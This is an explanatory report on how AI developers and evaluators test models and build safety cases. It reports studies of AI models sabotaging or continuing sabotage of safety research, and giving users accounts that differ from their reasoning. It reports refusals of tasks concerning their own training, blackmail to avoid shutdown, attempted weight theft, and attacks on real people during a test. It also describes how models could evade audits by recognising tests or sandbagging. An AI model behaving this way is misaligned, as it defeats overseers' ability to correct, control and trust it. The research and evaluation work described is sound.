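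Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that small design choices, such as the order of options in a multiple-choice question, can change a result, and that Anthropic wants developers to publish the statistical uncertainty of their scores. That uncertainty matters when a developer claims a new model is safer. If the old model fails 6 of 300 trials and the new one fails 3 of 300, the measured failure rate has halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

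### Weak elicitation

A test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring when the model fails at the task. But the model may fail because the testers did too little to bring out its ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, better tools, more attempts and further training.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The 64% figure is more relevant when a user can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a program meant to break into a computer. Users also have months to improve their methods, while the testers may have had days.

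One genuine success in these tests therefore proves that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that this particular effort didn't bring it out. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do too little to bring out their models' abilities, and so underestimate them, without publishing enough for outsiders to tell by how much. It also says the companies don't explain, especially for biological and cyber threats, why their results should count as evidence of safety when the models often seem to perform well.

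A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers that a model might do this because a human told it to, to improve its chances of being deployed, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Testers can train the model on tasks of the same kind and reward success. If it still fails, a lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation. This training takes time and expertise, and it works only for tasks where the trainers can recognise a correct answer.

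### The UK institute's test for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the more detailed tests of what a model will do of its own accord. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early, pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

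The team built its test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model simulates another's surroundings. The simulating model wrote the messages from human colleagues and made up the output of any tools the tested model called. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, the simulating model could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. To make the setting more realistic, the team copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by examining the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers.

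The scenarios varied in the aim of the research, the method, whether the work might lead to the tested model being changed or replaced, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Some aims were ordinary, such as making a model better at mathematics. Others were more sensitive, such as weakening a model's tendency to preserve itself. The team chose these sensitive aims partly because of how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5 had behaved. In every scenario, the model could quietly do the work badly.

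Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. In most of them, a model had made an imperfect choice for reasonable reasons. The grader was hard to tune without real cases, so the study gives little idea of how often the grader would miss sabotage.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused the sensitive tasks openly. Some of their stated reasons were that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, that they should not take part in their own training, and that a human should approve such broad changes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The researcher can see an open refusal and give the work to someone else, so it is not sabotage. But it gives the tester no evidence of how the model would have done the task.

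The refusals also provide a small example of elicitation. When a model working alone stopped without doing the task, the software sent it an automatic message asking it to continue. Both Claude models sometimes reconsidered after two or three such messages and did the work. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have overestimated how unwilling the models were.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later, larger version of the test, with 297 scenarios and four newer models, including pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Again, no model started sabotage on its own. If the scenarios were independent trials and a random sample of real work, the rule of three would put each model's rate of sabotage below about 1%.

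This result is strong evidence against indiscriminate sabotage, but very weak evidence against the more dangerous kind, in which a model sabotages only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. A model that sabotaged 5% of its tasks indiscriminately would have had less than one chance in a million of completing 297 independent scenarios without sabotaging any. A model that waits for a safe opportunity might get through all of them, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not catch it.

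The newer study also tested what models do when they take over from another model that has already begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. The situation is artificial, though it could arise in a company where one agent picks up another's work. Mythos Preview had a clean record in the first test, but that result did not extend to every situation involving sabotage.

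### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness raised the chance of danger from 2.3% to 8.6% in the example above. Researchers look for it by reading the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, or by asking the model directly to tell a test from real use.

In Souly and colleagues' study, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team couldn't read its reasoning, so the zero is not very informative.

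The team also showed the models pairs of transcripts, one from the test software and one from the institute's own use of Claude Code, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the difference. The simulated office was convincing, but models are seldom asked to do such sensitive work, so they could recognize the test from the tasks. Better simulation can't fully solve this problem, but the problem matters less if the model will do the same tasks in real use, since it would presumably be suspicious there too.

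Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be more common in later models. Anthropic found signs of it in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

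As cheema points out, Anthropic reported how common the awareness was but said little about how it changed the model's behaviour. A safety claim depends on that change, because a model that recognises every test but acts the same anyway is no harder to assess than one that recognises none. But if an unsafe model recognised the test 43% of the time and always passed when it did, the share of unsafe models passing would rise from 20% to about 54%, and the chance that a model that passed is unsafe would rise from 2.3% to about 6%.

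Some of Anthropic's other figures suggest that awareness doesn't explain all the differences between models. The company put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed computer environment, and gave them tasks that mostly required breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, so the large difference in their sandbox results probably has another cause. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from a different test.

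Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they might install. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that the model had wrongly described these people as simulated. A model that makes this mistake in real use could do serious damage. The institute also found that Mythos 5 often carried out attacks of a kind it called harmful when questioned separately. Asking a model what it thinks is right therefore can't replace testing what it does.

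Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. To that end, Anthropic revised the tool that the UK team had used (*Petri 2.0*, 2026), and Business Standard reports that the company now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work done there. Anthropic accepts that more realistic tests aren't enough. For Mythos 5.2, it also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and attempts to read the model's internal workings.

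### Choosing the checkpoint that passes

A developer usually tests many checkpoints and releases one. Suppose that every checkpoint from a training run is unsafe, and that each has an independent 10% chance of passing the safety test. If the developer tests ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the developer keeps testing checkpoints until one passes than when it tests only one.

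Suppose again that the run has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that safe checkpoints pass 95% of the time. If only one checkpoint is tested and it passes, the chance that the run is unsafe falls to 1.2%. If the public knows only that at least one of ten checkpoints passed, the chance is about 6.7%.

The full record of test results would be more informative than the final pass alone. If one checkpoint fails and the next passes, with no real change between them, the chance that the run is unsafe is about 17%. That is higher than before any testing, because safe checkpoints rarely fail this test. A developer that publishes only the final pass hides the failure, which is the most important part of the evidence.

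The 65% figure probably overstates the role of luck. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so if one fails a test, the next will tend to fail it too. Developers also change the model between tests, and if they have fixed the fault, the earlier failure is no longer evidence against the new version.

But the developers may have fixed only what the test measures. If training data resembles the test questions, the model can learn to behave well on those questions while remaining unsafe elsewhere. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on this danger.

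The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the developer doesn't use to train the model or choose the checkpoint. If an unsafe checkpoint has an independent 10% chance of passing the held-out test, the chance that an unsafe run passes both stages is 6.5%, down from 65% for the first stage alone. A model that passes both then has about a 0.8% chance of being unsafe. Anthropic's advice to use new and varied test data serves the same purpose.

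Testing many checkpoints also gives the developer a good chance of noticing if a model is hiding bad intentions, because the model would have to hide them throughout training, including at stages when it was less skilled at doing so. This does not settle how far results from earlier checkpoints apply to the released version.

A held-out test loses its value if the developer keeps retraining and retesting a failed model until it passes, because the test has then become part of the selection process. To avoid this, the developer can keep several tests in reserve, or leave the last one to an outside evaluator who doesn't reveal the questions. Neither precaution helps if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

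## How is a safety case built, and how is confidence in it judged?

A decision to release a model rarely depends on one test, so the developer has to combine many results and explain why they are enough. A safety case is a document that does this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A system card that reports the same tests is not a safety case if it doesn't explain why the results are good enough.

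The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Railways did so after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment in the late 1980s, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals, and the operator, who knows the system best, shows how it meets them. This suits industries that change too quickly for detailed rules, and Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI is one of them.

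A safety case has four parts. The examples in the table come from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as safe enough | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the developer has met the objective | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event |
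| Evidence | The facts behind the argument | Test results, reports from expert attackers, forecasts of later improvements |
| Scope | The system and conditions that the case covers | Anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI monitor reports suspected misuse to staff |

The scope should also specify which changes to the model would require a new case. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with roughly 10% of the computing power used in pre-training. Anything beyond that requires a new case.

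Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The simplest way to persuade them is with an inability argument. The safeguard and disposition claims correspond to what Buhl and colleagues call control and trustworthiness arguments. A fourth option, deference, relies on other AI systems to verify that the model is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated sixteen more specific arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three criteria.

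### A case about cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. OpenAI could not have made this argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, but the template still illustrates well how the parts of a case fit together.

It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Claims are statements about the model or the world, arguments explain why lower claims establish a higher one, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. This is a simplified version with one branch written out:

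- Claim 1: Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Argument: Every cyberattack is of either a new kind or a known kind, so the developer needs to deal with both.
  - Claim 2: The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
    - Evidence: Plans for monitoring attacks, revising the case and taking the model offline.
  - Claim 3: The model would not make attackers significantly better at known kinds of attack.
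    - Argument: A model that can't help with the easiest harmful attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
    - Claim 4: The model can't make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
      - Argument: A model that could do this would score well on suitable test problems.
      - Claim 5: The model scores below the apprentice level on the test problems.
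        - Evidence: The test results, and an independent review of how the testers obtained them.
      - Assumption: The test problems are a good guide to real attacks.
        - Evidence: Experiments with people of known skill, and expert opinion.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step in the safety case. Goemans and colleagues list eight, and a finished case would need an answer to each.

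The weak point at the top of the tree is claim 2. Nobody can test a model on attacks nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch for them after release. A new kind of attack might do damage before anyone notices. Evidence that the developer can detect attacks and shut the model down quickly would answer this, unless the developer has published the weights and can't withdraw them. A developer might also be reluctant to shut down a profitable product. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest that an independent authority could oversee that decision.

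The next step depends on a list of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The list may be incomplete because governments keep some methods of attack secret, though working with national cybersecurity agencies would partly address this. Another possible defeater is that the tasks that are hard for AI models aren't always the ones that are hard for people. A model might fail at a beginner's attack but be useful for one that experts find hard, so the developer should also test some of the harder risk models directly.

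To test claim 4, the developer needs proxy tasks, which are test problems that stand in for the real activity. Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text. These are easy to grade because the model either finds the text or doesn't. The developer compares the model's score with those of people at different skill levels.

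Testers under commercial pressure might choose problems that the model does badly on. An outside check of the selection would make this harder. A model could also get a low total score but solve the few problems that matter for a particular attack, so separate limits for each skill would help.

Weak elicitation may make the test results understate the model's skill. For example, a government with a private database of software flaws could train the model on better material than the testers had. The testers can't obtain that database, so the most they can do is set the alarm well below the dangerous level of skill. This margin is called a safety buffer.

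The eight defeaters don't include a difference between the tested version and the released one. Suppose the developer ran the exercises on a checkpoint and then continued training. The results could be accurate for the checkpoint, yet claim 5 could be false of the released model. The most direct solution is to repeat the exercises on the release candidate, which is practical here because a computer can run and grade them. Otherwise, the developer has to add a claim that the released model is no better at these tasks than the tested one. That claim needs its own evidence, such as both versions' scores on a smaller set of problems and a record of the training in between.

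The assumption that links the test problems to real harm is probably the hardest part to support. Experiments can compare people working with and without the model, but real attackers may have much stronger motives than the volunteers in a study. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of reliable data from such experiments makes an inability case less credible. Using test problems that are easier than real attacks helps, because a model that fails them will probably fail at real attacks too.

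### How doubt accumulates

Barrett and colleagues assessed confidence in part of this case using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first arranges the argument so that each conclusion follows logically from the claims below it. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Finally, someone must decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

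The method also involves judging how much each piece of evidence adds to confidence in a claim. If a claim was already 90% likely and a test raises this to 91%, the test has added little, even though the final figure is high.

Goemans and colleagues support claim 2 with plans but give no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues wrote out part of the missing argument, using hypothetical details. They started from the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, which is a further claim. The three estimates each need evidence and a reason to think that the evidence reflects real conditions, which brings the number of elements to seven. With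 made-up probabilities of 60% to 90% for each element, the chance that all seven hold is about 17%.

Doubt accumulates even when each step looks strong. Suppose an argument has five steps, all of which must hold, and each has an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that the whole argument holds is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts:

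1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

The second calculation does not require the steps to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that both do. The true figure is at least 75% however the steps are related, and it could be as high as 95% if a single mistake would break all five steps.

| Number of steps at 95% each | Chance that the argument holds, if steps are independent | Lowest possible chance | Confidence needed in each independent step for 99% overall |
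|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.95% |

Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements of their safety case fragment to have 95% confidence in the whole fragment. They doubt that anyone could reach that level for claims about cyber misuse, and a complete safety case would have many more elements.

The model may be safe even if the argument fails, so the chance that it is safe can be higher than the 77% chance that the argument holds. For example, the argument fails if the shutdown takes two days instead of one, but there may be no attack during the extra day. If the model would be safe in half of the cases where the argument fails, q is about 0.89, which is still well below the 0.99 that a dangerous release might require.

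Doubt about the argument also limits how small a risk the developer can credibly claim. Suppose a developer argues in a safety case that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000. Reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, but think the chance would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

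A developer can reduce this doubt with a second line of argument, for example that filters would block harmful requests even if the model could answer them. If each argument has a 77% chance of holding and they fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is about 95%. But it is hard to show that they fail independently, as it was for the combined programs that Butler and Finelli studied.

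### Where the probabilities come from

Probabilities are harder to obtain than to combine, because some claims in a safety case are about the future, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline. Others depend on experts' opinions about a technology with a short history.

Barrett and colleagues tried using AI models as the experts. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and gave each a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the group's answers and made a new estimate, for up to five rounds. The researchers first checked the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel's probabilities were closer than the Metaculus forecasts to how often events happened.

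They then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. It rated seven 62% to 73% likely to be true. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to resist training meant to bring out its abilities. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is consistent. It may still be inaccurate, because copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, whatever roles they play.

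Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. The calculations can also penalise careful work, because a developer that adds a necessary but uncertain claim to its case will get a lower score than one that leaves the claim out. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors can correct for this by hand, but the corrections are subjective too.

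Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the figures mainly to compare versions of an argument and to see where more work would help, and Barrett and colleagues agree. A developer could reasonably use the figures to decide which test to run next, but a claim based on them that a model is "95% safe" would not deserve much trust.

### Ranking defeaters and informing executives

A team can't investigate every defeater at once. Barrett and colleagues propose starting with those that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would require the largest changes to the system if they turned out to be true. The team would rank the rest with a score:

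score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team disproved it, and effort is a rating from 0 to 1. A team can weight the factors differently.

In the example, one defeater is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on the claim that attacks would be detected within a day. It scores 1.38, based on a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The other defeater, that managers might ignore the shutdown plan under pressure, scores 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first.

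The formula is flawed because it adds probability and impact. A defeater with a probability of 0.9 and no impact would score 1.5 at the same effort, and the team would start with a question that didn't matter. Multiplying probability by impact would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues note that probability dominates in their example and advise teams to check how the weights affect the ranking.

The executives who make the final decision may have little technical training or time, so Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page diagram for them. It would separately rate the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of agreement among outside experts and the numerical confidence, so that a strong score in one area can't hide a weak one in another. Barrett and colleagues also want an evaluator to sign a statement that explains why the case is sound, what doubts the evaluator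 explored and what evidence would disprove the conclusion.

People tend to accept more risk when told of a 90% chance of no harm than when told of a 10% chance of harm, so Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance of harm. They also suggest testing the diagrams on people like those who will use them.

### One-sided arguments and missing data

The developer usually writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model. Barrett and colleagues warn that people in this position tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and may do so without realising it.

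Their remedy is to have other people attack the case, as opposing lawyers do in court. The people who wrote the case first look for flaws themselves, for instance by imagining that the release has gone badly and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company then look for more, and outsiders do the same after them. The writers revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

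For this to work, the outsiders need access to the model and the full record of testing, including any failures the finished document leaves out. Their pay should not depend on the verdict.

Another difficulty is the lack of data on failures. Reactor designers can use decades of records on how often pumps and valves break. Nobody has similar records for a new model, and data from older models may not apply to it. Makers of cars and aircraft software also have standards that set how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough.

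Goemans and colleagues respond by stating their top claim in words, because they think a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody can achieve yet. Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce them. This is sensible, but it leaves a regulator without a clear way to tell whether a model meets a limit such as 1 in 100,000.

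### What AI developers left out

Safety engineers have also criticised how AI researchers adapted the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that these researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation. If the AI version omits most of what is done there, those industries' experience is not a reason to trust it.

Feakins and colleagues think the most important omission from AI safety cases is the work that comes before testing. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one part of the process. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. Developers would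 first list the ways the model could cause harm, then try to remove each danger, reduce what they can't remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For biological weapons, for example, they might change the training data, then teach the model to refuse related requests, then add further safeguards.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting claim 2 with evidence but no argument. This criticism seems fair, because when Barrett and colleagues wrote out part of the argument, they found several assumptions that the original had left unstated. The criticism about timing applies less well to Buhl and colleagues, who briefly recommend drafting the case during development and updating it after release. Starting early would also help with the version problem, because the developer would have a record of what changed between checkpoints.

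Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, is also lead author of the BIG argument, a broader structure from the University of York. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values such as fairness and privacy), integrated (connecting technical evidence to the setting in which people use the system) and grounded (relying on established safety engineering). The structure has separate arguments for ethics, the whole system, AI models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models.

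One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors worry that it might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and engineers have to penalise that mistake in training. A safety case should let a reviewer trace the clinical danger to the technical measure against it. This is easier for a hospital system with one purpose than for a chatbot with millions of users. A broader case also contains more claims, so numerical confidence in it would probably be lower.

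Even a complete safety case can become a formality, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". A review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to this danger. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that no conclusive evidence shows that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem reasonable. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, though practitioners are hardly neutral.

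The danger of paper safety may be growing, because AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that whoever approves a release should have to show that they understand the case. That person would have to explain it, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it, and would also list anything they did not understand. The researchers designed tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried the tests on anyone.

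## How have developers argued that a model was safe enough?

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot "sabotage risk report" on Claude Opus 4, an early attempt to write out a full safety argument for a model already in use (Anthropic, 2025). The report assesses the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excludes deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible.

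"Very low" is a vague standard that a reader could take to mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control, which would allow a release at the lower of those risks but not at the higher. Anthropic gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the possible routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on one.

Anthropic wrote the report for practice, and no release depended on it. Opus 4 had been available since May, and the company had judged it too weak at AI research to need such a report under its policy. But Anthropic expected later models to need one.

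### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first claim is that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. The model sometimes got two-digit sums wrong and called software functions that did not exist. A long secret plan would give it many chances to make such mistakes.

The second claim is that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide what it is doing on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic used three tests:

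- In SHADE-Arena, the model has an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and must finish both without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it always gave the secret task away in its written reasoning.
- In a research test, the model has to do machine-learning work badly on purpose. Opus 4 was about as good at this as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In general, its attempts were either obvious often enough for a monitor to catch or not really sabotage at all.
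- In the last test, the model must choose how often to take a blatantly harmful action when someone makes occasional checks. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the most realistic conditions, but somewhat better when the monitored cases looked obviously different from the unmonitored ones.

Anthropic admits that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability on any of these tests, so a better effort might have shown the model to be more capable of sabotage.

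The third claim is that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The evidence came mainly from an audit of the final model and earlier snapshots. The audit used more than a dozen kinds of test, and people spent hundreds of hours talking to the models. Some early snapshots took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because the training data included transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deception. Anthropic added measures that largely removed this behaviour.

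In some extreme simulations, the final model occasionally tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down, or to steal its own weights, but it did so openly. Reviewers caught no subtle attempts. Anthropic argues that if the model had been making them, some would have been only moderately subtle, and reviewers would have caught those. This argument is reasonable if the model's subtlety varies from case to case, but weaker if the model acts openly in some situations and has learned to hide its attempts completely in others.

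Anthropic had also tried its audit methods in two exercises on models that its researchers had trained to have hidden flaws, and the auditors found the flaws both times. Sonnet 3.7 gave some further reassurance, since it had behaved after release much as it had in testing.

The three claims support each other, so all three become less certain if Anthropic has underestimated what Opus 4 can do. The audit behind the third claim would provide little evidence if the model could recognise tests and hide its goals. Anthropic considers that unlikely because of the second claim, which it bases partly on the first.

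Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning the training data of future models or copying its own weights out of the company, and rated the strength of the obstacles to each. It was least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to damage the company. A leak needs only one action, so the model's unreliability offers little protection, and in simulations Opus 4 had sometimes emailed journalists or the police about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic thinks a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other routes.

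The report ends with a table of events that would cast doubt on its claims. One is a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests. Another is a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least three months' worth of progress at the early 2025 rate. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic had decided that the report's conclusions also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which had shown worrying signs of evaluation awareness.

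### What METR's review changed

Anthropic asked METR to review the report and gave it an unredacted copy, an internal review, sample data from the audit and answers to a list of questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic and METR revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained.

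The most important of these, which concerns the second claim, is that Opus 4 might be able to notice a test or keep quiet about a goal even if it cannot hide a complex plan, because neither may be complex. METR thinks a model could pick up such habits in training without ever writing down any reasoning about them. If so, evaluation awareness could have weakened the audit more than Anthropic allowed, which is METR's second significant issue. The third is that Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which might be easy if the company took few precautions.

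METR was also less impressed by the exercises with deliberately flawed models. The flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that auditors would find a rare or sophisticated one. METR rejected Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little from pretending to be unreliable, because a misaligned model might do so to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving while it waited for a better opportunity.

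METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct an error. A model's written reasoning is less trustworthy as evidence if training has penalised it for writing down bad intentions. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It blamed the error on internal miscommunication. An outsider who saw only the finished report could not have found the error.

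In its review, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. Anthropic could read the review before publication to protect confidential information, but made no changes.

METR accepted the conclusion despite its objections because earlier models had caused no such trouble and Opus 4 had limited abilities. Both reasons weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it had relied on.

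### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's early 2026 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same words, "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. For the review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of a broader February 2026 report on Anthropic's models in general.

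By August 2026 the argument had become much more elaborate. Anthropic organised the misalignment part of that month's *Risk Report* around eight claims, each with its own degree of confidence. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it. According to Anthropic, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while evidence from deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how it trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

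Whether four modest arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that "unlikely" leaves a 20% chance that an argument is mistaken, and "somewhat unlikely" leaves 35%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all four arguments are wrong is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. If one underlying mistake could defeat all four, the chance could be as high as 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a shared mistake is easy to imagine. If models behave well whenever they suspect a test, that would distort the assessment of the current models and may have distorted what Anthropic learned from the earlier ones.

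Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk that summer. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had rated "very low", and reported no new concerning alignment properties. On 1 September it rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 "low rather than very low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later it kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5.

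Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had nevertheless achieved the best results of any model so far on the company's main automated alignment test. The two facts are compatible because the test scores measure how a model behaves in simulations, and the incidents had given Anthropic reason to trust simulations less. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and said that its testing "still has limits".

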